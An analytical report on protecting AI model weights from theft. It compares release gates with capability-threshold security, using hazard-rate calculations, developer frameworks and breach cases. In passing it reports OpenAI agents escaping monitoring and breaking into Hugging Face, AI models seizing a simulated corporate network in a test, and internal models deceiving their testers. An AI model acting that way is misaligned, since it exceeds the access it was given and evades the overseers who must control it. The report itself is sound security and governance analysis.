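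If a developer is certain to publish a model's weights, a thief who steals them shortly beforehand gains only a head start. But a developer cannot responsibly be certain of that until it has tested the model. If the tests show that it should keep the weights private, doing so helps only if nobody has already stolen them. The need for security before release is therefore even more obvious with a release gate for open models than with other gates.

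### What would show that release dominates

These arguments show that release adds risk, without showing that the risk was absent before. Customers' misuse and distillation are real harms, but they are different from weight theft, and counting them as theft would make release the main source of risk by definition. The wider spread of copies and the loss of obscurity do increase the risk of theft, but that risk already existed.

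To compare the two parts, one can use a hazard rate, the chance of theft per month given that nobody has yet stolen the model. Let *b* be the rate from the copies that exist whatever the gate decides, such as checkpoints, research variants and archives. Let *r* be the extra rate that release brings, including any rise in attacks on those older copies once thieves know about the model. If the two rates are constant, the added part dominates when

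*r* × (months after release) > *b* × (months before release + months after release).

For a model that exists for four months before release and stays in service for twelve, *r* would have to be more than a third higher than *b*. That is quite possible, but it does not follow from the number of copies. Many serving copies could be safer than a few research copies, because serving software does the same job every day and a developer can lock it down tightly, while researchers keep changing the models they work on and need more freedom.

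Attack exercises could test this directly if the same team tried to take weights from the research cluster, the serving systems and a partner's cloud, with similar time and resources for each. Developers could also compare the rate of serious intrusion attempts before and after they announce a model. The best evidence would be a record of actual thefts that showed when the thief got in and which system the copy came from. If most thefts came from serving systems or partners, or from older copies only after a launch had drawn attention to them, that would favour the view that release dominates.

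A count of known incidents will tend to overstate the share that happens after release, unless developers have searched equally hard for intrusions before it. Distillation goes through the developer's own service and leaves millions of logged requests, while the theft of a checkpoint may never be discovered.

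## The case for tying security to measured capability

A developer can also base a model's security on its measured capability, rather than on whether it is in training or has been released. It gives all its models ordinary good security and adds stronger protection once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that its policy sets in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted such policies. A model may cross a threshold during training, during internal use, after release or never. The approach directs money and effort to the models that could do the most harm. Its weakness is timing, because strong security takes months to build and nobody can measure a model before it exists.

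### Why developers do not protect every run equally

The main reason for the position is cost. Developers start many training runs, most of them small experiments, and most of the resulting models would do little harm in a thief's hands. Stronger protection is worth buying when

(reduction in the chance of theft) × (harm if the model is stolen) > (cost of the protection).

Stealing a weak model would do almost no harm, so expensive protection for it is wasted even if many thieves are trying. A capability threshold is a rough way to identify the models for which the expected harm from theft is large.

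Much of the burden of strict security falls on researchers' daily work. Thiergart said that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. American security clearances take too long to obtain for the industry's needs, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

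*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security for OpenAI's research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI introduced these measures mainly to contain its own models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so they are an imperfect guide to the burden of keeping thieves out. But isolated networks and fewer standing privileges serve both purposes.

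The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because a developer does not buy security separately for each run. A secure cluster protects every model trained on it, and once it is built, each additional run mostly just inconveniences researchers. Developers also don't have to run every experiment there, since only the few largest runs are likely to produce a model with new dangerous abilities. A realistic alternative to thresholds is therefore to train those few models on the most secure cluster from the first day. Anthropic has begun to require restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that does this still has to judge which models are sensitive, but it does so before training.

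### What OpenAI requires at High and at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area.

A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. Critical is for models that could open a new route. In cybersecurity, one test for Critical is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

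| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Required while OpenAI develops the model | Required during development, at a stricter standard; development halts until OpenAI has specified that standard |
| Safeguards against malicious users | Required before external deployment | Required during development as well |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model | For cybersecurity, required before large-scale internal deployment | Required during development |

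High requires security controls before the model goes to customers. It can look like a rule about release because the safeguards against malicious customers can wait until then. In the self-improvement area, security controls are the only safeguard that High specifically requires. A model that speeds up AI research may be more useful to a rival laboratory than to a criminal, so theft is an obvious concern.

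The framework is less clear about when OpenAI will find out that a model has reached High. OpenAI tests covered models before deployment, and it tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk sooner. If a model turned out to be more capable than forecast, OpenAI could therefore do most of the training under weaker protection and discover that the model had reached High in a test shortly before launch.

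Unlike RAND, OpenAI also does not tie its High controls to a class of attacker. It lists practices such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch described the list as mostly security principles and themes, and objected more generally that OpenAI did not discuss how much assurance would be enough. Two companies could follow every item and still differ greatly in which attackers they could keep out.

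The Critical level is stricter but even less defined. Read literally, the instruction to halt development lasts until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security controls. But another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them would not be enough. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. It was still planning that update in August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It also strengthened the protection of weights that already existed.

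No revised framework appears to have followed by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model can move from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. The first review brings the company's checks closer to training, but it comes at the end of the research stage, after the first checkpoints have been saved.

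Some of OpenAI's protections apply whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. Crossing a threshold therefore adds protections to those already in place.

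### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out deployment measures for the risks of using a model and containment measures for the risks of possessing one. The risks of possession included the danger that someone would steal a model and use it to produce weapons of mass destruction. METR drew a similar distinction sixteen months later.

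Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level had its own containment and deployment measures. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities were about to exceed its ability to contain them. The capability thresholds therefore applied to training as well as release.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced "containment" with a security standard, separate from its deployment standard. If a model crossed a threshold and the company could not protect it adequately, even with temporary measures, the last resort was to withdraw the model under the deployment standard or delete its weights under the security standard.

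The company first activated its ASL-3 standards in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the files are so large, these limits make theft slow. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic designed the standard to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders with unusually extensive access.

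Anthropic activated the standard because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with biological and similar weapons. From the beginning, therefore, the company applied its strongest protection on suspicion, without a conclusive measurement.

#### Version 3 and the threshold declared in November

Version 3 of the policy, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise not to train models beyond a certain level unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that one reason was that tests had failed to show clearly whether models crossed the thresholds. In biology, for instance, they could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. Anthropic also doubted that the United States would soon pass strict federal rules. Its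 chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers might set the pace.

Anthropic would now keep developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival.

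The argument for such exceptions is that one more dangerous model adds little to an existing risk. This is fairly persuasive for misuse by customers, who can use the rival's model instead. But for theft, it depends on whether the rival has published its weights. If the rival offers its model only through a hosted service, with filters and account checks, a thief would still gain something new by stealing the second model.

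Under the new policy, the ASL-3 measures should continue to apply across Anthropic's models and security must now cover insider threats, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also recommended that the industry adopt RAND's SL4, with protection against insiders including the chief executive, but it kept these recommendations separate from what it planned to do alone. Mowshowitz concluded that the policy was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and that readers mostly had to trust the company.

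Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. On 10 November, the company declared that it had met the research threshold, which concerns AI assistance doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the decision on its overall progress and on future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the stock market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before the declaration, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

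The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But a threshold that a company can meet because of models it has not built is no longer based on measured capability. This is probably an improvement for weight security.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit of the three about security, because it matches its thresholds, called critical capability levels, with levels on RAND's scale. In the 2025 versions, the company recommended:

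- SL2 for models that could significantly help people attack others with biological or similar weapons, or carry out high-impact cyberattacks
- SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research
- SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team at comparable cost

Google DeepMind reasoned that a model useful for making weapons needs less protection than one useful for AI research, because the people who would gain most from help with weapons have low or moderate skills and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A model that can do AI research is more attractive to states and rival companies, and may allow a thief to build more powerful models.

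A model's thief and its eventual user may be different people, although the reasoning about weapons assumes they are the same. A competent criminal group, which SL2 is not meant to stop, could steal a model and sell it, or somebody could post it online, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. A threshold policy therefore has to consider who might obtain the model after the theft, as well as who might steal it.

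Google DeepMind also recommended its levels for the whole industry, and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. All three companies have therefore left themselves some room to do less if their competitors do less.

### Security takes longer to build than a threshold takes to cross

A developer that waits for a test result trains a model, measures it, learns that it needs better defences, and only then starts building them, even though the weights have existed since training began.

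Suppose that a test reveals a dangerous ability *D* months after the model acquires it, and that the required defences take *L* months to build. If the developer began building them *S* months before the test result, the model will spend

*D* + *L* − *S* months

behind weaker defences than the policy calls for, or no time at all if this figure is zero or less. With a delay of one month, nine months of building and no head start, the model is underprotected for ten months. Pausing training would not protect the files that already exist. The developer could instead delete the weights or disconnect them from every network, at the cost of not being able to use them.

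The best public figure for *L* comes from RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026). RAND adapted 262 security controls from NIST's general catalogue to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considered highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

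Six to 12 months is a design target, so an actual project could take longer. A company that already has many of the controls may need less time, and introducing them step by step brings some of the benefit early. But SL3 is only the middle of RAND's scale. SL4, which Google DeepMind recommends for automated research and Anthropic recommends for the industry, presumably takes longer.

OpenAI's thresholds show how quickly the need for security can grow. In February 2026, the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it could not rule out Critical for the next model, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical. A company that started RAND's programme on the day of the February launch would have finished between August and the following February, so at best it would have reached SL3 just as it needed stronger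 security.

These dates come from one company's judgements about one kind of ability, and progress elsewhere may be slower. But with only six months between thresholds, waiting for a test result is a poor plan, and developers need another way to get a head start on security.

Some thresholds are defined in ways that lengthen the delay. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in self-improvement if it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. By the time the company confirmed this, the model would already have produced most of a year's worth of ordinary progress, or more. OpenAI calls this threshold a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

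In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei drew the general conclusion that companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In the formula, a slower pace lengthens the head start a developer gets from any given warning.

### Forecasts, safety margins and tests during training

Developers have three ways of getting a head start without protecting everything at the highest level, and their frameworks use all of them.

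Developers can forecast what a model will be able to do. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before it formally decides that the model has. It treats models that it expects to reach the Critical threshold with the same caution as models that have reached it. Because the necessary security takes six to 12 months to build, a useful forecast has to cover models whose training may not have begun. The forecast can be imprecise, because the developer only needs to know that some model in the next generation will probably need SL3 or SL4.

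Underestimating a model's capabilities does much more harm than overestimating them. A forecast that is too low leaves a dangerous model behind weak defences, while one that is too high means the company builds its defences early and can use them for a later model. The OpenAI model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company could make the same mistake when deciding how well to protect a model's weights.

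A safety margin lets a developer act before a model reaches a dangerous threshold. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic planned to test its models with each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well the training uses it. The company aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that passed one test could then grow fourfold and still be below the threshold at the next.

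This margin was meant to stop a model from crossing the line unnoticed between tests, and it is too short for building a security programme. A four-month training run that uses computing power at a steady rate has used a sixth of its final total after about 20 days. A warning at that point leaves just over three months before the run reaches six times that amount, but RAND's shortest estimate for reaching SL3 is six months. The developer would have to pause the run for the remaining time and continue to store the early checkpoints with whatever protection it already had.

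A margin can also take the form of a rule for uncertain cases. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and tools may later bring out more. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test leads to stronger security, which is the right default if the main worry is theft.

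Safety margins reduce the savings that justified thresholds. If tests can rarely show that a leading model falls below the threshold, nearly every leading model gets the stronger protection, and the threshold mainly exempts small ones. Anthropic seems to be roughly at this point, since its ASL-3 measures now apply across its models. Protecting nearly every leading model is still much cheaper than guarding every experiment.

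Tests during training are worth having because they help developers find out sooner that a model has acquired an ability. OpenAI's framework provides for them when a forecast suggests severe risk during development. But testing does not help developers build defences any faster. A partly trained model may also do badly on a test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so a low score at one checkpoint is weak evidence that the file is harmless.

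Of the three, only forecasting can provide the six months or more that RAND's programme requires. Margins and early tests can help correct a wrong forecast if most of the defences are already in place.

### Delaying a run until the defences are ready

A developer can also delay training until its security is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was doing this with its next leading model and had moved the start of pre-training, the first large training run, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, and that it had raised the standards it must meet before training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

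*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay in releasing a model, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported that the company had delayed training. The difference matters for theft because a model awaiting release already has finished weights on disk, while a model whose training is delayed has no weights to steal. Anthropic had separately held back the general release of some models until its filters against misuse improved.

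The six weeks came on top of earlier work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. It is unclear how many of those issues could have helped a thief reach the weights, but the total suggests that a company can activate a strict security standard and still have much to repair more than a year later.

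Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 would take as long as China's lag, so an American developer that stopped training until it reached SL3 could lose its lead over China. This explains why companies prefer to build defences while they continue to train, and why Amodei wants rules that bind everyone.

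Amodei proposed that authorities should be able to block training as well as deployment when a model's security does not match its capability. According to Johnson, he preferred this to limits on computing power for AI research because it gives companies an incentive to develop better safeguards. Companies could start training sooner by improving their security faster.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the improvements are sufficient. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it had chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so the article accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The public cannot settle the question, but an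 outside evaluator could if given access to the training schedule and security plan.

The delay is voluntary and short, and Anthropic continued smaller research and development during it. But it is closer to METR's recommendation than to the original idea of a capability threshold, because the company acted on the expected abilities of a model it had not begun to train and put the security work first.

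### Whether anyone can stop the most capable states

All of this assumes that a developer that starts early enough can reach the security level it needs. That assumption is reasonable for SL3 but disputed for SL5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Thiergart believes SL5 is difficult but possible. The task force she helps lead has about 40 members from across the industry, and in May 2025 it aimed to give American laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years. She thought the work should ideally take one or two. Her approach is to make the systems radically simpler, because every additional component gives an attacker another opening. It may also require air-gapping, or physically separating a network from all others. There is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States or to hire only American citizens, so other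 controls would have to compensate for those weaknesses.

She left open whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5, the highest security level. If it couldn't, the company would have to give up some protection at release, however well it had protected the model during training.

Some security practitioners doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use from a determined state for as long as two years. They also expect companies to refuse the most burdensome requirements, such as complete isolation, and to adopt weaker substitutes under the same name. Auditors could check for such substitutes by comparing what a company has built with the published standard. It is harder to tell from public evidence whether the measures would stop a determined state, because a file may have stayed safe only because no state seriously tried to steal it.

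The disagreement affects every capability threshold that requires this level of protection. If SL5 is achievable in two years, developers should start building it about two years before they expect to train a model that needs it. If it is not achievable, a company told to halt until its defences are adequate would have to halt indefinitely, or train the model and accept that a leading intelligence service could probably take it. Thiergart argued that even partial success would make an attack much more expensive. That could deter some states and delay others. If a model's value to a thief declines as newer ones appear, a delay of a year or two may provide most of the protection it needs.

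## How much of the theft risk falls before release

Neither developers nor outsiders know how likely a given model is to be stolen this year, but one can assume theft rates and calculate how the risk divides between the months before release and the years after it. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, only a small part of the risk falls before release, yet withholding the model removes much less of the remaining risk than one might expect.

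### A constant hazard rate in each stage

If *h* is the hazard rate, a model that nobody has yet stolen escapes theft during a very short time d*t* with probability 1 − *h* d*t*. Multiplying these probabilities over a stage of length *t* gives exp(−*ht*), the chance that the model gets through the whole stage. To escape theft altogether it has to get through every stage, so the probabilities for the stages multiply and their exponents add. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

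*P* = 1 − exp(−Σ *ht*),

where Σ means a sum over the stages. When the sum is small, *P* is only slightly below it.

The example below follows a model for three and a half years. Its theft rates are illustrative, not estimates. The rate is highest after release, because there are more copies of the model and it attracts more attention. It is lowest once the model is archived, because few people and systems access it.

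| Stage | Annual hazard (illustrative) | Years | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4% | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| Internal use | 6% | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Release | 10% | 1 | 0.100 |
| Storage | 2% | 2 | 0.040 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 0.165 |

A sum of 0.165 means the chance of at least one theft is about 15 per cent. The six months before release contribute 0.025, roughly a seventh of the total. For half of the risk to come before release, with the later rates unchanged, the average rate in those six months would have to be 28 per cent a year, nearly three times the rate during release. So far the example supports the view that release is the main control point.

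Instead of releasing the model when the six months are over, the developer can archive it, continue to use it internally, or delete every copy.

| Decision after six months | Sum | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Release for one year, then store for two | 0.165 | 15.2% |
| Refuse release, store for three years | 0.085 | 8.1% |
| Refuse release, use internally for three years | 0.205 | 18.5% |
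| Refuse release, delete every copy | 0.025 | 2.5% |

Archiving the model nearly halves the risk of theft, but using it internally for three years raises the risk above the figure for release. Deleting the model still leaves a 2.5 per cent risk, because it has already been exposed to theft for six months. Only not training the model would reduce the risk to zero. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments approve frontier models at several points, and recommends approval before training partly to protect against theft.

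### How a refusal can leave the risk as high as before

A release gate cannot change the first 0.025. It determines only which stages follow, so its effect depends on what the developer does with a model it doesn't release. In the example, a year of internal use is safer than a year of release, but three years of internal use add 0.18 to the sum, while one year of release and two of storage add 0.14. Two years of internal use followed by one of storage would also add 0.14, so refusing release would then not change the sum.

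Much of this difference arises because the released model is used for one year and the refused one for three. If the developer used the refused model internally for one year and then stored it for two, the chance of theft would be about 12 per cent, lower than with release. A refusal therefore raises the risk in this example only if the developer uses the model for considerably longer than it would have sold it. That is a strong assumption in a field where companies replace their best models within months, though a company might well keep using a specialised model it had decided not to sell.

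International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* recounts a November 2026 Axios report that the two companies were struggling to control internal systems more powerful than those available to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The article was about models that deceive the people testing them, but the remark applies equally to theft.

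A release gate leaves more risk in place than the share that falls before release. Only a seventh of the total comes before release, but a developer that refuses release and archives the model still has a summed risk of 0.085, just over half of the original 0.165. The difference between that seventh and the 0.085 comes from three years of storage. To reduce the storage risk, the developer has to delete the model or guard the archive better, and a rule about public access doesn't require it to do either.

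### Which assumptions matter

The 15 per cent figure deserves little weight. Doubling every rate would raise it to about 28 per cent, but the four options would stay in the same order and a seventh of the risk would still fall before release. The comparison depends on the relative sizes of the rates and on how long each stage lasts. For instance, release would be riskier than three years of internal use if the rate during release were above 14 per cent a year. Someone who thinks that publicity and the copies used to serve the model greatly increase the danger can therefore accept the method and still conclude that refusing release helps.

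The rates also combine very different attackers. Release may raise the rate sharply for a criminal group but hardly change it for a foreign intelligence service, which does not depend on the publicity. If the rate is the same in every stage, the chance of theft is the same whether the developer releases the model, archives it or uses it internally. At a flat 5 per cent a year, that chance is about 16 per cent over three and a half years, and only deletion reduces it. *Certified Safe* attributes the largest risks to theft by a well-resourced actor such as a foreign state. If that is right, a release gate is least effective against the thefts that pose the largest risks.

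The formula treats each month as independent of the ones before, but real intruders can get into a network and wait. RAND noted that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that hide inside a network, go undiscovered for years. A group that enters the research cluster during training may prefer to take the finished model six months later. The theft would then fall in the internal-use stage, although the defences failed during training. Early security is more valuable than the example suggests, because keeping such a group out during training also lowers the rates in later stages.

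Rates can also change from one year to the next, even if the developer does nothing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked AI models to take over the research section of a simulated company network. The models had a network connection but no passwords and no instructions beyond the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same for $168.

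The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, one of Windows' main defences against password theft was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Even so, a model stored today will face attackers with much better tools in two years. Developers will also have better tools for finding their own weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the rate will rise or fall.

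The formula also counts every theft equally, however much harm it does. Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, so a theft in the fourth month may be far more serious than one in the fortieth. Weighting each stage by the model's value at the time would increase the share of risk before release and reduce the share from the long period in storage.

### Published estimates of the chance of theft

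Real estimates are scarce, and those below do not separate the time before release from the time after it.

The feasibility scores in RAND's 2024 study cannot be used as hazard rates, because each covers a single operation and often only one step towards the weights. Calculating an annual rate would also require the number of operations per year and the chance that a whole chain of steps succeeds. RAND cautioned that many attempts raise the combined likelihood of success. For example, if ten independent operations each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 per cent.

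In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) defined RAND's levels numerically. A developer meets a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights in an attempt lasting less than two months. A developer that only just meets this standard has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights if one such attacker tries in a year. Six separate attempts over the year would raise that chance to about 26 per cent. A company can therefore reach its target level and still face a higher annual risk than any in the worked example.

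Dean also reported an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops. He described a "strong consensus" among them that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and took this as a sign that current security falls far short of stopping a state. In the scenario itself, China succeeds in early 2027. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than other specialists, but they also know more about the defences than most forecasters do.

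A December 2024 copy of *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, shows a median forecast of 65 per cent that someone will steal or leak the weights of any frontier laboratory's system before 2030, but only six people had answered. Spread evenly over five years, 65 per cent corresponds to a hazard rate of about 21 per cent a year for the whole industry. If the leading laboratories together had 20 models worth stealing, and thieves took them one at a time, the rate for each model would be about 1 per cent a year.

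A market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, implied a much higher rate for a narrower event. In May 2026 it gave a 41 per cent chance that Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose, before 2027, a cyberattack in which the company believed a proprietary model's weights had been stolen. With under eight months left, that implies a rate of about 80 per cent a year, although part of it may reflect the possibility that a company would disclose an older attack. Two automated traders gave lower estimates of 18 and roughly 25 per cent, and one pointed out that companies have every incentive not to disclose a breach.

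The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Opinion may have changed between 2024 and 2026, but play money and small numbers of participants are probably enough to explain the difference. Neither figure is a good basis for choosing *h*.

Narrower questions have produced much lower estimates. On Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a median probability of 1 per cent to a leak or hack of Meta's OPT-175B by the start of 2023. None occurred by then, but two months later users leaked the weights of LLaMA, another Meta model. A correct forecast about one model over a few months is therefore weak evidence about the general rate of leaks.

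In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and that the models involved included one OpenAI had not released. On another forecasting question, 14 Metaculus forecasters had by September put a 7 per cent chance on someone confirming before 2027 that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's weights. This estimate also leaves out any theft that isn't confirmed by then.

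### Known cases by stage

A list of actual thefts, with the stage at which each occurred, would be better evidence than any of these forecasts. Weights escaped in three well-known cases, none clearly before release.

Two of the models got out during limited distribution. LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta sent it to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive said the Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024 came from an employee of an early customer. Both companies had already chosen to share copies with some outsiders, so these were failures of restricted release.

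The third case is closer to the ordinary meaning of theft. NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-generation services, announced in October 2022 that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. The weights of its image generator spread through file-sharing networks within days of the product's launch. The theft became known after release, but the files came from internal storage, not from the servers that handled customer requests. If the launch attracted the thief, release increased the danger to copies that already existed.

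These cases have little in common with the theft of a leading model in 2026. The files fit on one ordinary hard drive, so they were easy to share, whereas the largest models take up terabytes. Meta and Mistral had also voluntarily given out copies, which the leading American companies rarely do with their best models.

#### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities that the company had offered only to a small group of partners. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the outsiders were a small group who communicated through a private Discord channel, and they got in by guessing the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced it. No one has reported that they obtained its weights.

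The group had advantages that made its guess more likely to succeed. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

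Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The incident does not count as a theft in the hazard model because the group could only send questions to the model and did not have its weights. The developer can end that kind of access by closing the connection, while a group with the weights can keep using them indefinitely. The incident still shows that a developer's control over a restricted model can fail on the first day, through a contractor and a predictable address. It also happened after release under the definition of a release gate, because partners already had the model.

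The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a person connected to the access told Bloomberg the group could also reach other unreleased models. If so, withholding those models from everyone outside Anthropic did not keep the group from reaching them. The claim comes from an interested person by way of an aggregator, so it deserves little weight without confirmation.

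### No confirmed theft from a leading laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This finding seems to conflict with the NovelAI break-in if it covers every AI company, but it appears to be right about the leading laboratories. None of them had publicly confirmed a theft by early December 2026 either, despite a year of serious security incidents.

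In several of these incidents, intruders got far into a company but, according to the available accounts, did not reach its models. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach private code at OpenAI during security testing. Another firm, Cathedral, tested Anthropic through the company's official programme for reporting flaws. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, relaying The Washington Post, says that Cathedral spent several days trying to breach Anthropic's directly protected software without success. It then turned to outside services that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration, and its AI agents reached sensitive information within 12 hours.

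That information included salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages in which staff discussed new frontier models. Anthropic said the testers did not get direct access to source code, weights or users' conversations, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral filed its report. This is modest evidence that Anthropic protects its weights better than its office software. But the messages show that a competent intruder can learn about unreleased models without accessing the models themselves, which makes secrecy a weaker protection before release.

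The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several cases, the attackers wanted keys that let them run AI models at someone else's expense. One of the platforms, Fireworks AI, said it had found no evidence that the intruder had accessed models or training data.

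#### Why the short list proves little

Thefts of access keys are relatively easy to notice because the victim sees the traffic, or at least the bill. Wiz traced one stolen key to about 800,000 requests in 30 hours and another to about 1.7 million in 13 hours, and put the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. When somebody copies a file of weights, the original stays in place and still works. The main sign is an outgoing transfer of data, which a thief can disguise or spread over weeks.

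The known leaks came to light because somebody posted the files publicly. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based on detected operations would systematically understate how often advanced attacks occur. Even a developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation or because investigators ask it to.

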